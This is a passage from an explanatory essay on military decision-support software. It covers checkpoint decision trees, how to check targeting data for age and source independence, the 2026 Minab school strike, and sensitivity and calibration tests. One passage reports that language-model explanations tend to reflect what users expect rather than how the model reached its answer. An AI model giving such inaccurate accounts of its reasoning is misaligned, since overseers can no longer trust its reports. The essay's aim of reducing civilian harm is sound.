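The first question is based on the view of instructors and veterans that insurgents would not waste two suicide attackers on one car. A car with more than one occupant is therefore treated as civilian, but a lone driver is not assumed to be an attacker, since many innocent people drive alone. The last question covers other signs of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report about a particular car, so an attacker who obeys signals in order to get closer may still be detected.

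The tree's first question alone would have cleared 890 of the 1,053 harmless vehicles. Soldiers had caused 183 of the 204 civilian casualties in incidents with those 890 vehicles. The tree would have wrongly labelled 78 lone drivers as hostile, 74 because they did not obey and four because they showed other signs of a threat. Keller and Katsikopoulos compare these 78 errors with the 204 casualties and conclude that the tree would have cut civilian casualties by more than 60%.

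The 204 are people soldiers actually hurt, while the 78 are drivers the tree would have mislabelled. Each of those drivers was alone, so there would have been roughly 78 casualties if soldiers had hit them all. In reality, incidents with those vehicles produced 13 casualties. But the comparison assumes that nobody is harmed in the 975 vehicles the tree clears, even though Keller and Katsikopoulos would still allow warning shots at them. In the 733 incidents where soldiers went no further than a warning shot, there were 33 casualties. At that rate, firing warning shots at all 975 would add about 44, bringing the total to 122, which is 40% below 204. This estimate is rough, but the reduction is still large on fairly unfavourable assumptions.

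Nobody knows how many attackers the tree would miss. It clears any car carrying two attackers, and Keller and Katsikopoulos accept that insurgents could exploit this. They reply that the army could then change the tree, although it would probably learn that it needed to from an attack. Soldiers also have to count the people in a car as it approaches, perhaps at night, whereas the reports were written after the event. Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest that soldiers use telescopic sights or infrared equipment to count them.

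### Teaching a rule to junior officers

Banks and colleagues tested whether inexperienced officers could use a rule taken from experts. They gave six instructors at the British Army's Infantry Battle School 32 versions of one task, in which a platoon must secure a road junction so a convoy can pass. The versions differed in 14 factors, such as visibility and the strength of the enemy. For each version, the instructors rated four courses of action (attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower) from 1 to 6. Three factors were enough to predict about 80% of their decisions: how good the platoon's own approach was, how strong the enemy was, and whether civilians were present.

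The researchers then randomly divided 58 officer cadets and junior officers into two groups. They had been in the army for a year and a half on average, and none had been on operations. Everyone first judged three scenarios. One group then spent about two hours learning the three-factor rule and applied it from memory to three more. The other group judged its second set using only its existing training.

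The study measured accuracy as closeness to the instructors' average ratings. The group that learned the rule went from 1.09 points away to 0.98, and the other group went from 1.13 to 1.06. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The rule group reported lower mental demand, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The groups did not differ in time pressure, effort, their rating of their own performance or overall workload.

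It is still impressive that two hours of training on three facts left the officers no worse than their standard training did. However, the test favoured the rule, because the six scenarios came from the 32 that the researchers had used to build it, and the same six instructors supplied the right answers. The rule might therefore have been expected to beat standard training. A trial with 58 people is also too small to show that two methods are equally good, and nobody checked whether the instructors' choices would have secured a real junction.

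The rule also applies only to a narrow question. Banks and colleagues note that an officer who has decided to attack still has to choose between the left and right flanks. They expect such rules to supplement the existing planning process.

### Deciding what the problem is

Ranking options is useful only after somebody has worked out what the options are for. John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that Boyd cared most about orientation, whereas popular versions of the loop stress speed. Orientation is the picture of the situation that people form from their experience, culture and new information, and it shapes what they look for and which actions they consider.

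The soldiers' rule and the tree, for example, are both ways of telling attackers from civilians. Yet in all but a handful of the incidents in the checkpoint reports, the people who failed to obey a signal were harmless. A thoughtful sergeant might conclude that drivers were not seeing or understanding the signals, and move the warning sign 200 metres up the road. Software that ranked vehicles by threat would never produce that recommendation, though it might save more lives than any improvement in sorting vehicles.

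Philosophers make a related argument from practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) give the example of an enemy soldier who is bathing. A targeting system may correctly identify him as a lawful target, while a person might see a reason to hold fire. They argue that no designer could train a system on every such factor.

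Wood and Rebera accept some use of the software by commanders. They treat judgement as a limited supply that tiredness and overload use up. In their example, a commander can handle the threats she faces now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She could give the software a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to save her judgement for harder decisions. Wood and Rebera would have her try more predictable software or capable subordinates first.

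This makes it important that commanders still have judgement to draw on. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, argue that officers acquire practical wisdom by deliberating, so those who habitually accept a system's recommendations may lose it, even if the recommendations are good. This is a plausible prediction, but they do not test it by measuring officers' judgement before and after the use of such systems. They add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

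Orientation and practical wisdom are hard to test. Johnson reports that critics have called Boyd's loop pseudoscience, and he defends it as a helpful analogy rather than a tested model. An analogy can draw attention to a neglected step, but it cannot show that officers perform that step better than software. Wood and Rebera argue that if people could write this kind of sensitivity down as rules, somebody would probably have programmed it already. That argument is less persuasive for trained models, which do not depend on written rules.

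### Certainty, and rules that people can read

Intuition feels just as certain when it is wrong. The captain in the empty street would be just as sure of an ambush if the shops had closed for a holiday she had forgotten. Mentally rehearsing her plan would not reveal the mistake, because she would picture a town full of insurgents. The Israeli army's interviewers also trusted their impressions of recruits, even though those impressions predicted almost nothing.

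Trust in an officer's intuition should therefore depend on whether her work has given her regular patterns and prompt feedback to learn from. Checkpoint duty gave soldiers little of either. There were only seven recorded attacks in six years, so most soldiers would never have seen the kind of attack they were trying to recognise.

This objection largely does not apply to Gigerenzer's rules, because they do not depend on how confident anyone feels. But the rules are not an argument for letting officers decide as they see fit. The checkpoint tree is itself a standardised algorithm, since every soldier asks the same questions in the same order. Burgess's count of favourable facts about offenders on parole was also a simple rule of the kind Gigerenzer defends. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to use simple rules that people can inspect or complex models that they cannot.

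People can remember a simple rule under stress. Officers easily recall a six-part checklist for describing an area of operations, unlike an official diagram with nearly 30 factors, according to a 2019 article from NDU Press. People can also find a simple rule's faults before they use it. A sergeant who reads the checkpoint tree can see that it would let two attackers through, whereas a model with millions of weights might have the same gap without anyone knowing.

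The enemy may also be able to work out a simple rule, perhaps by watching a checkpoint for a week. And nobody can find a missile launcher in hours of drone video with a short list of questions. Even to answer the tree's first question, a soldier needs good eyesight or a good camera. An army could use a complex model to count the people in the car and leave the soldier with three questions he can remember.

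## Testing the data before acting

A third position lets the software recommend, but a leader may act only after checking the data, the settings of the analysis, and the consequences of an error. Its supporters hope to keep the speed and consistency of a fixed procedure while a person catches its mistakes. The leader checks the data first because later steps seldom correct errors in them. A program that ranks targets correctly by military importance may still put a hospital near the top if the database lists it as a command post.

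Officers who distrust the software need this test as well. The captain who recognises an ambush and the staff that compares three routes both rely on maps and reports that other people compiled.

### Five questions about an entry

Suppose an officer shows a commander a list of buildings to strike, and one is labelled "naval barracks". The commander cannot visit the building, but she can ask where the label came from. A good answer includes the original observation, such as an analyst identifying sailors' quarters in a satellite image taken on a known date. If the officer only names a system, such as Maven, that is a bad answer because she learns where he found the label but not who chose it or why.

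She should also ask how old the information is. An entry has at least two dates, the day somebody last edited it and the day somebody last observed the building. She needs the second, because an analyst can change the first by correcting a spelling, without looking at the building.

Missing information is harder to notice. If the entry for civilians is blank, an analyst may have looked and found none, or nobody may have looked. The commander can ask what would be visible if the label were wrong, such as a playground, a public entrance or a crowd of children at eight in the morning, and whether anyone has looked for it. "We have no reports of civilians" is a bad answer unless the officer can say who could have reported them.

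The officer may add that three reports call the building a barracks. This is weak support if two of them copied the third, so the commander should ask whether the sources are independent. The officer can answer only if someone has traced each report to its first observation and counted the separate observations.

Lastly, she needs to find out whether the databases exchange corrections, rather than assume that somebody would have told her unit about an error. An analyst at another agency may note that the building is now a clinic, but the note helps only if it changes the entry on the commander's list or at least adds a warning beside it.

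A commander can ask these questions without technical training. A bad answer is a reason to trust the label less, though it does not prove that the building is a clinic. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much confidence in the label should fall.

### How much a flag is worth

A classifier, which is software that sorts things into categories, searches 10,000 sites. Of these, 2% are military, which makes 200. The classifier detects 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it flags 180 military sites and 490 others:

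share of flagged sites that are military = 180 / (180 + 490) = 27%

The classifier detects 90% of military sites, but far fewer than 90% of the sites it flags are military. An officer could easily confuse the two figures. They differ because of the base rate, which is how common a thing is among all the cases examined, before any evidence about one case. Other sites outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If the same classifier searched a naval port where half the sites were military, 95% of its flags would be right. Soldiers who learned to trust it there could also trust it in a city, where most of its flags would be wrong.

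The commander now consults a second source of equal quality and keeps only the sites that both sources flag.

| Evidence | Military sites kept | Other sites kept | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Second source copies the first | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Second source copies half its answers | 171 | 257 | 40% |
| Second source is independent | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

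An independent source confirms 90% of the 180 military sites and wrongly confirms only 5% of the 490 others. A source that copies the first agrees with it every time, so the share of confirmed sites that are military stays at 27%, even though the file shows two sources in agreement. If the second source copies half its answers and reaches the rest independently, the share rises only to 40%.

Two sources are independent here if, when one is wrong about a site, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it too. Two agencies with their own satellites are not independent if their analysts both start from the same old label. Nor are two models that were trained on the same pictures and both mistake any building with a walled yard for a barracks.

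Requiring agreement means the commander now misses 38 of the 200 military sites instead of 20. About one in eight of the sites she keeps is still not military.

### Old records

If 3% of sites change use each year, the chance that a site keeps the same use for seven years is 0.97^7, or about 81%. A record that was correct when made therefore has about a 19% chance of being wrong after seven years, and about a 26% chance after ten.

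Agreement between sources is also less useful when their observations are old. If both independent sources in the example looked at the sites seven years ago, 87% of the sites they agreed on were military then, but only about 70% still are. With a third independent source from the same year, 99% of the sites all three agreed on would have been military then, but only 80% would be now. Without a newer observation, the staff cannot raise the current figure above 81%, however many old ones it collects.

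An army could estimate its real rate of change by reinspecting a random sample of its old entries. The rate for military bases may be much lower than 3%. Even at 0.5% a year, a list of 1,000 seven-year-old entries would contain about 34 sites that had changed use.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during school hours. The fullest public account of how the school became a target is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said there were limits on what they could share. The Pentagon had not published that inquiry by September 2026, so outsiders could not check most of the details.

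The evidence that the missiles were American is stronger. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, though President Trump at one point blamed Iran. A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and Just Security notes that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate Tomahawks. U.S. Central Command carried out the attack. According to the Miami Herald, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told the Senate that an American bomb may have destroyed the school.

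Counts of the dead differ:

- Airwars (2026), whose researchers identified victims by name and grouped them into families, records at least 157 killed and 95 wounded.
- Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).
- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
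- A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites reports of about 120 children among at least 175 dead.
- Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, as Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, an article for CNN.

In all the counts that separate children from adults, most of the dead were children.

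### A change visible from space

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Officials did not know exactly when the school had opened, but an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Anyone checking whether the site was labelled wrongly could have seen these signs of a school in an image taken nearly eight years before the strike.

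At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. The tool was not linked to the official database the United States uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. The people Bloomberg interviewed described only a remark about changes at the site, so the note may have been less explicit than in some retellings, where the analyst identifies a school.

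Other people reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the database. Connecting the two systems might have brought the 2019 note to a commander's attention, but the lack of a connection does not explain why the later reviews led to no correction. The reviewers may have missed the school, or seen it and assumed that correcting the entry was somebody else's job. The published accounts do not establish the reason.

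The database's weaknesses were well known. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

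The Defense Intelligence Agency sent Central Command the site with a code marking the school building as a military target, and officers there used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had updated the data for this site.

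Reports also differ on how old the information was. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. If seven years is right, its age cannot explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 would have shown the fence, the entrances and the sports field. Either nobody examined it closely, or whoever did already believed that the building belonged to the navy. People seem to have trusted the building's label, which was older than the picture.

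### Warnings and an optional check

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to verify old intelligence again, and that senior commanders set these alerts aside before the strike. Two of the three said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The old intelligence came from MIDB and MARS, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The reports imply that the school's entry carried a warning, though they describe the warnings only in general terms.

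If these accounts are right, the program already flagged old data, evidently by comparing an entry's date with today's date. That takes only a fixed rule, so the military did not need cleverer software. But commanders could override the alert without first getting a new picture.

Analysts had also updated some of the entries before the war, according to Aydogan, starting with mobile and higher-threat sites and leaving fixed ones until later. This order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, since a missile launcher may move within the hour and a building stays where it is. But a building's use can change while its coordinates remain correct, so the missiles could hit exactly the point the planners had chosen and still hit a school.

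American targeting doctrine includes an optional procedure, called target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the operation, but that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

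The law gives commanders less choice than the doctrine does, because it requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In September, according to the Los Angeles Times, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do so at Minab and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, although its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

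The word "feasible" matters for a list this long. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess them. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each entry with a recent image, 50 analysts could check 1,000 entries in ten hours each. The half hour is a guess, and some sites would take much longer. But The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional commands. A basic check of every fixed site therefore looks possible, at least if commanders require it before the list goes forward.

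### What the staff expected of Maven

The site was entered into Maven as a naval facility, along with many other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it among the targets recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists. The officials told Bloomberg that much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the result, and that confidence in the military label remained high throughout. Most of these reviewers were probably equivalent to copies of the first source in the worked example. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" can judge whether a naval facility is a lawful target, and a commander can read the lawyer's approval, but neither has made a new observation of the building. The imagery specialists were best placed to make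 one, but the public accounts do not establish what pictures they saw.

Some of Central Command's personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials. It is not clear why. They may have assumed that software which combines more than 150 kinds of data also compares them, but such software can display an old label on top of a new photograph without checking whether the two agree.

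According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in them, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract provides. Palantir could therefore be right about its contract while the staff relied on a check that nobody was making. A commander could find such a gap by asking who checks the dates and insisting on a person's name.

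Sources disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven then used. The Decoder repeats a claim that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The officials the newspaper interviewed thought human error was a more likely cause of the strike than new technology. Klare calls AI's part in the strike unclear, but also cites a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

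These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The wrong label existed years before the war, so a language model did not invent it. Software may still have moved the label onto a strike list faster than people could check it, and the staff's reliance on Maven may have made them less likely to try. No published evidence shows that Claude selected the school.

A similar error happened in 1999, long before this software existed. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. At Minab, some of the staff seem to have assumed that a program had done so.

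### The new checks and the unpublished report

After the strike, Palantir built tools into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well the tools work without knowing how many anomalies they missed and how many of their alarms were false.

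Such tools can compare only the information they have. They could have caught the error at Minab from a recent image, or from the 2019 note if somebody had connected the system that held it. Some targeting experts propose an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing each mismatch. A public map would probably be a more independent source, because it is unlikely to copy its labels from a military database. But the tools could also encourage staff to rely on software to catch stale data, as some did before the strike. Those who expected Maven to do this in February were wrong. With these tools they would be partly right, so they may have even less reason to check for themselves.

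The Pentagon's report could settle much of what remains uncertain about the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted his findings in April. Cohen reported in July that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility within a week. Nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant intelligence. A U.S. official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that long-standing failures had caused the delay. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the defence secretary's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way.

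The most useful fact in that report for anyone designing a test of the data would be how many other entries on the list were as old as the school's. Checking a few such entries would have taken very little time, but if there were hundreds, commanders would have had to delay much of the first day's attack or strike many sites without knowing what they were now used for. Admiral Cooper told senators that the school was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, but investigations by human rights groups and journalists contradict him.

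## Testing the analysis and preparing for error

Correct data can still lead to a bad recommendation, because the software turns the data into a ranking using analytic parameters that somebody chose. A commander often sees only the ranking. Under the third position, she therefore tests the analysis as well as the data, and prepares for errors that neither test reveals.

### What to ask about the analysis

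Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and the software ranks a northern crossing (option A) above a southern one (option B). Before she accepts A, the commander can ask her staff:

- What did the software optimise?
- Which threshold and weights did it use?
- What did it assume about the enemy?
- When it stated this much confidence in the past, how often was it right?
- Does this crossing resemble the cases on which engineers tested it?

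The software may have ranked the crossings by how soon the first vehicle reaches the far bank, but the commander needs the whole brigade across before dawn. Better data would not fix this, because the software would still rank the crossings by the wrong measure.

The threshold determines which errors the software makes. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 180 of 200 military sites and 490 of 9,800 others. If an engineer raises the threshold so that the classifier detects 70% of the military sites and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 140 military sites and 98 others. The share of correct flags rises from 27% to 59%, but the classifier misses 60 military sites instead of 20. The lower threshold may suit a search in which a drone is sent for a closer look. The higher one wastes fewer flights, though 59% is still far too low for a strike without further evidence. CSET recommends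 that commanders prepare their forces to adjust such settings as conditions and their tolerance for risk change.

Assumptions about the enemy need more scrutiny than physical calculations. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind CSET's advice to commanders, separates predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions of what people will do. It cites research showing that few tactical or operational models of human behaviour have ever been adequately validated. Staffs still find these models useful for organising a decision and challenging a commander's assumptions.

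The staff can calculate how many vehicles an hour the bridge at the northern crossing will carry, but it is only assuming that the enemy's reserve will stay where it is for six hours. The commander can have the staff rerun the analysis with two hours instead. If option A still leads, she can stop worrying about the reserve. If option B now leads, the staff knows to send the next drone to look for signs that the reserve is moving.

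Trained models often fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Models can also fail in the same place when people's behaviour changes. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

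If the software includes a language model, changing one input and rerunning the case is a better test of a recommendation than asking the model to explain it. According to Probasco and colleagues, such explanations tend to reflect what users expect rather than how the model reached its answer.

### Changing the weights

Suppose the software scores the two crossings out of 10 on three criteria:

| Criterion | Option A (north) | Option B (south) |
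|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 6 |
| Safety | 4 | 8 |
| Supply | 5 | 6 |

It multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for supply, A leads:

A = (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 6.7

B = (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.6

An officer now moves 0.05 of the weight from speed to safety, so the weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. A falls to 6.45, B rises to 6.7, and the ranking reverses. This is a sensitivity test, which means changing a setting by a small, reasonable amount to see whether the recommendation changes.

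A change of less than 0.05 is enough to reverse the ranking. If supply keeps its weight of 0.2, the options tie when speed has a weight of about 0.486, and nobody can say that speed deserves 0.50 rather than 0.48. The scores are no more precise than the weights. If A's safety score is really 3.5 and somebody rounded it up to 4, A's total is 6.55 and B leads even under the original weights.

The commander should conclude that the analysis has not shown either A or B to be better, so she should not simply switch to whichever option leads after the change. It has shown that the choice depends on how much danger she will accept in return for speed. She has to make that judgement herself, and more precise calculations will not settle it.

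She can still learn from testing a wider range of weights. If she lowers the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the weight on safety by the same amount, A's total drops from 7.2 to 5.7, while B's rises from 6.4 to 7.0. B's total depends much less on the weights, which is a reason to prefer B if she does not yet know how much speed will matter.

A weighted total also lets high speed make up for poor safety. If the commander would refuse any crossing that scores below 5 on safety, however fast it is, she should set 5 as the minimum safety score. That minimum rules out crossing A under every set of weights.

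The test is easy to abuse. A staff that knows the commander favours the north can try weights until A comes first. Officers should therefore agree on the weights before they see the scores, and then vary them to see how much the ranking changes. If the same option ranks first under every reasonable set of weights, the commander can spend her time on something else.

### Stated confidence and past accuracy

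Classifiers often attach a confidence figure to each label. The figures are well calibrated if about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right, about 70% of those with 70%, and so on. A staff can check this only with a record of past labels and outcomes. If 200 past labels had 90% confidence and 150 of them were right, an officer should read "90%" as 75%. A record of only ten such labels would be much less informative, since a perfectly calibrated classifier would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

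An average can hide a condition in which the software does badly. Suppose the software gives 100 labels a confidence of 90%, and 78 of the 80 made by day are right, but only 12 of the 20 made at night. Overall, 90 of the 100 labels are right, which matches the stated confidence, but an officer deciding at night should expect only 60% of the night labels to be right.

*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study of military planning (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), warns that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers. It adds that armed forces generally do not yet have tools that detect such failures automatically or warn an operator when an error is more likely. A high confidence score is therefore a weak reason to skip other checks.

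Officers also need to know what a confidence figure refers to. The ICRC describes a possible output that gives 85% confidence that a vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The 85% applies to the identification of the tank, not to the recommendation. Suppose there is also a 70% chance that the tank will still be there when the shells land, and a 90% chance that no civilians are nearby. If the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 54%.

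A whole course of action may have no record to check. *From Reliability to Fit*, a U.S. Army War College publication, argues that asking whether a system is reliable enough to trust works reasonably well for systems that classify objects, but less well for those that generate plans or predict enemy behaviour. One difficulty is that a commander carries out a single plan and never learns how the others would have turned out. She should give little weight to a confidence figure for a plan unless somebody can show her the past cases behind it.

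### The adjustment in DASH 2

Software can contain a fault that none of these questions would reveal. In DASH 2, the Air Force experiment in which software matched weapons to targets, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the Department of War.

Supporters of standardisation can fairly cite this as evidence that an algorithm's errors are easy to correct. However, about three in ten of the tool's recommendations were invalid until somebody found the fault. An officer who asked about weights during a battle would probably not have found it. Evaluators could have found it by giving the tool problems with known answers and changing its settings one at a time.

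The department does not say what the adjustment was, and it may have been a change to the code rather than to a threshold or a weight. "Would have" suggests that the 90% is an estimate. If the developers calculated it from the same 20 or so problems that had exposed the fault, the corrected tool might perform worse on new problems.

More testing would catch more of these faults, but not all of them, and the ICRC warns that errors testers miss can pass into every later step. A commander therefore has to plan for a recommendation that passes her checks but is still wrong.

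### Planning for the recommendation to fail

A contingency is a way events may depart from what the recommendation assumes, together with the response the staff prepares. Staff can find contingencies by imagining that the plan has already failed. For example, the commander tells her staff that it is tomorrow morning and the northern crossing has failed, and gives everyone five minutes to write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a premortem. A junior officer may find it easier to explain an imaginary failure than to tell the commander that her plan is bad.

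Some answers will concern facts the software never had. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four long-range missiles of one type. The software finds two aircraft that can each carry two, and two available pilots. But its database does not record whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, so the plan may be impossible and somebody has to ask the squadron.

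For each serious reason, the staff prepares an alternative. For instance, if enemy artillery moves within range of the northern bridge, the second battalion goes south. Software could help with this. American planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's air operations, and they find it difficult to add targets in the last 36 because moving one aircraft disrupts many other missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that software could work through those changes quickly and present the options, much as delivery companies reschedule parcels. Nobody has yet built a system for this purpose, and it would need data that squadrons now keep in their own files.

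Before anyone moves, the staff should also agree on the signs that will stop the action, because officers who have already moved half a brigade will be tempted to explain a bad sign away. The signs should be specific, such as the engineers failing to open the bridge by 4 a.m., or a drone spotting civilians on the approach road. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation software can notify users when conditions they have defined occur. But people may be able to dismiss a notification, as commanders reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. Each sign therefore needs a named person with the authority to halt the action.

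Where possible, the commander should begin with a step she can undo. For example, she could hold her reserve at a road junction within reach of either crossing, or send a drone to look at a building before she sends a missile. Reversible steps also make it easier to decide when to act. Probasco and colleagues mention General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40% of the relevant information, and that a decision made after 70% is likely to come too late. Nobody can measure these percentages, but a commander can reasonably act on less information when she can reverse the step. When she cannot, it may be worth waiting. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

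The U.S. Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships, can fire automatically, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and follow a well-known procedure to do so. Probasco and colleagues want similar policies for decision-support systems, so that a commander can limit or end their use when conditions change.

That is possible only if the unit can work without the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that if leaders use the software to reduce the time and people involved in decisions, forces may become less resilient if it fails. If the claim about Maven and 20 people is right, the same 20 without it might manage about 1% of the work. A realistic fallback is therefore for the remaining staff to work through a short list of the most important targets using maps and radios, and they have to practise this beforehand.

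### Who checks what, and when

A commander with ten minutes cannot do an evaluator's work, so armies have to divide the checks by when people can make them.

Engineers and evaluators should finish their tests before deployment. They can measure the software's accuracy and calibration separately for day and night, winter and summer, and good and poor images. They can also vary each parameter to see which change the recommendations, and record the conditions in which the software should not be used. In a report produced with industry support, the Atlantic Council recommends testing systems in battlefield conditions that were absent from their training. Soldiers need to take part in the tests because an engineer may not recognise a useless plan. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre calls for business, technical and user groups to be involved, so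 that testing covers both operational and technical perspectives.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers every British defence project that includes AI. It requires suitably qualified staff. The ministry's supporting guidance includes sets of assurance questions and a template for a model card, a short document that typically records a model's purpose, test results and limits. Such a card could answer several of the commander's questions in advance. However, the ministry describes the directive as an "aiming point", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A British commander therefore cannot assume that her software meets every requirement, and should ask which ones it does not yet meet.

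Test results also go out of date. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The British directive requires further assurance whenever the model is modified, and monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which leaves the rate to somebody's judgement.

American rules have a larger gap. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that presents commanders with ranked courses of action. The software may face other reviews, but not the ones this directive sets for autonomous weapons.

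When the software produces a recommendation, officers compare the situation with the conditions on the model card, vary the weights, and check the output against another source. They also run the premortem, prepare the alternatives and look for missing facts, such as the pilots' qualifications. Afterwards they should record what the software recommended, what the commander did and what happened, because nobody can calculate the software's past accuracy without these records. Probasco and colleagues suggest that operators of software involved in lethal decisions pass examinations, and that each unit have a Responsible AI officer who reports errors to a central collection. In Britain, each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer with a similar title, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. An officer inside the unit would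 be closer to the people who see the mistakes.

At the moment of decision, the commander should have only a few questions left:

- Did the software optimise what I want?
- Which assumption would do most damage if it were wrong?
- Can we undo this, and what will make us stop?
- Is the attack lawful?

The ICRC insists that people must make the legal decision themselves. Relying on a single system's output to decide whether something is a military target is unlikely to meet the duty to assess the available information.

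### When there is time for only some of the checks

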